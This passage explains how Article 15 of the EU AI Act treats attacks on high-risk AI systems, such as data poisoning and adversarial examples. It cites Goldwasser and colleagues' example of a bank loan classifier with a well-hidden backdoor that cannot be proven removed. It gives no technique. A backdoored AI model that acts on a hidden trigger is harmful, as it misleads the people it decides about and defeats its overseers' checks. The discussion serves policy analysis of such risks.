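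The EU's AI Act makes some protection a legal duty. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, and lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They would cover a classifier that decides whether people get loans, like the bank's in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, but probably not the photo company's triage agent, since sorting bug reports isn't one of the uses the Act treats as high-risk. Article 15 requires measures against such attacks "where appropriate", but it doesn't require proof that they have worked, which the bank couldn't provide for a well-hidden backdoor.
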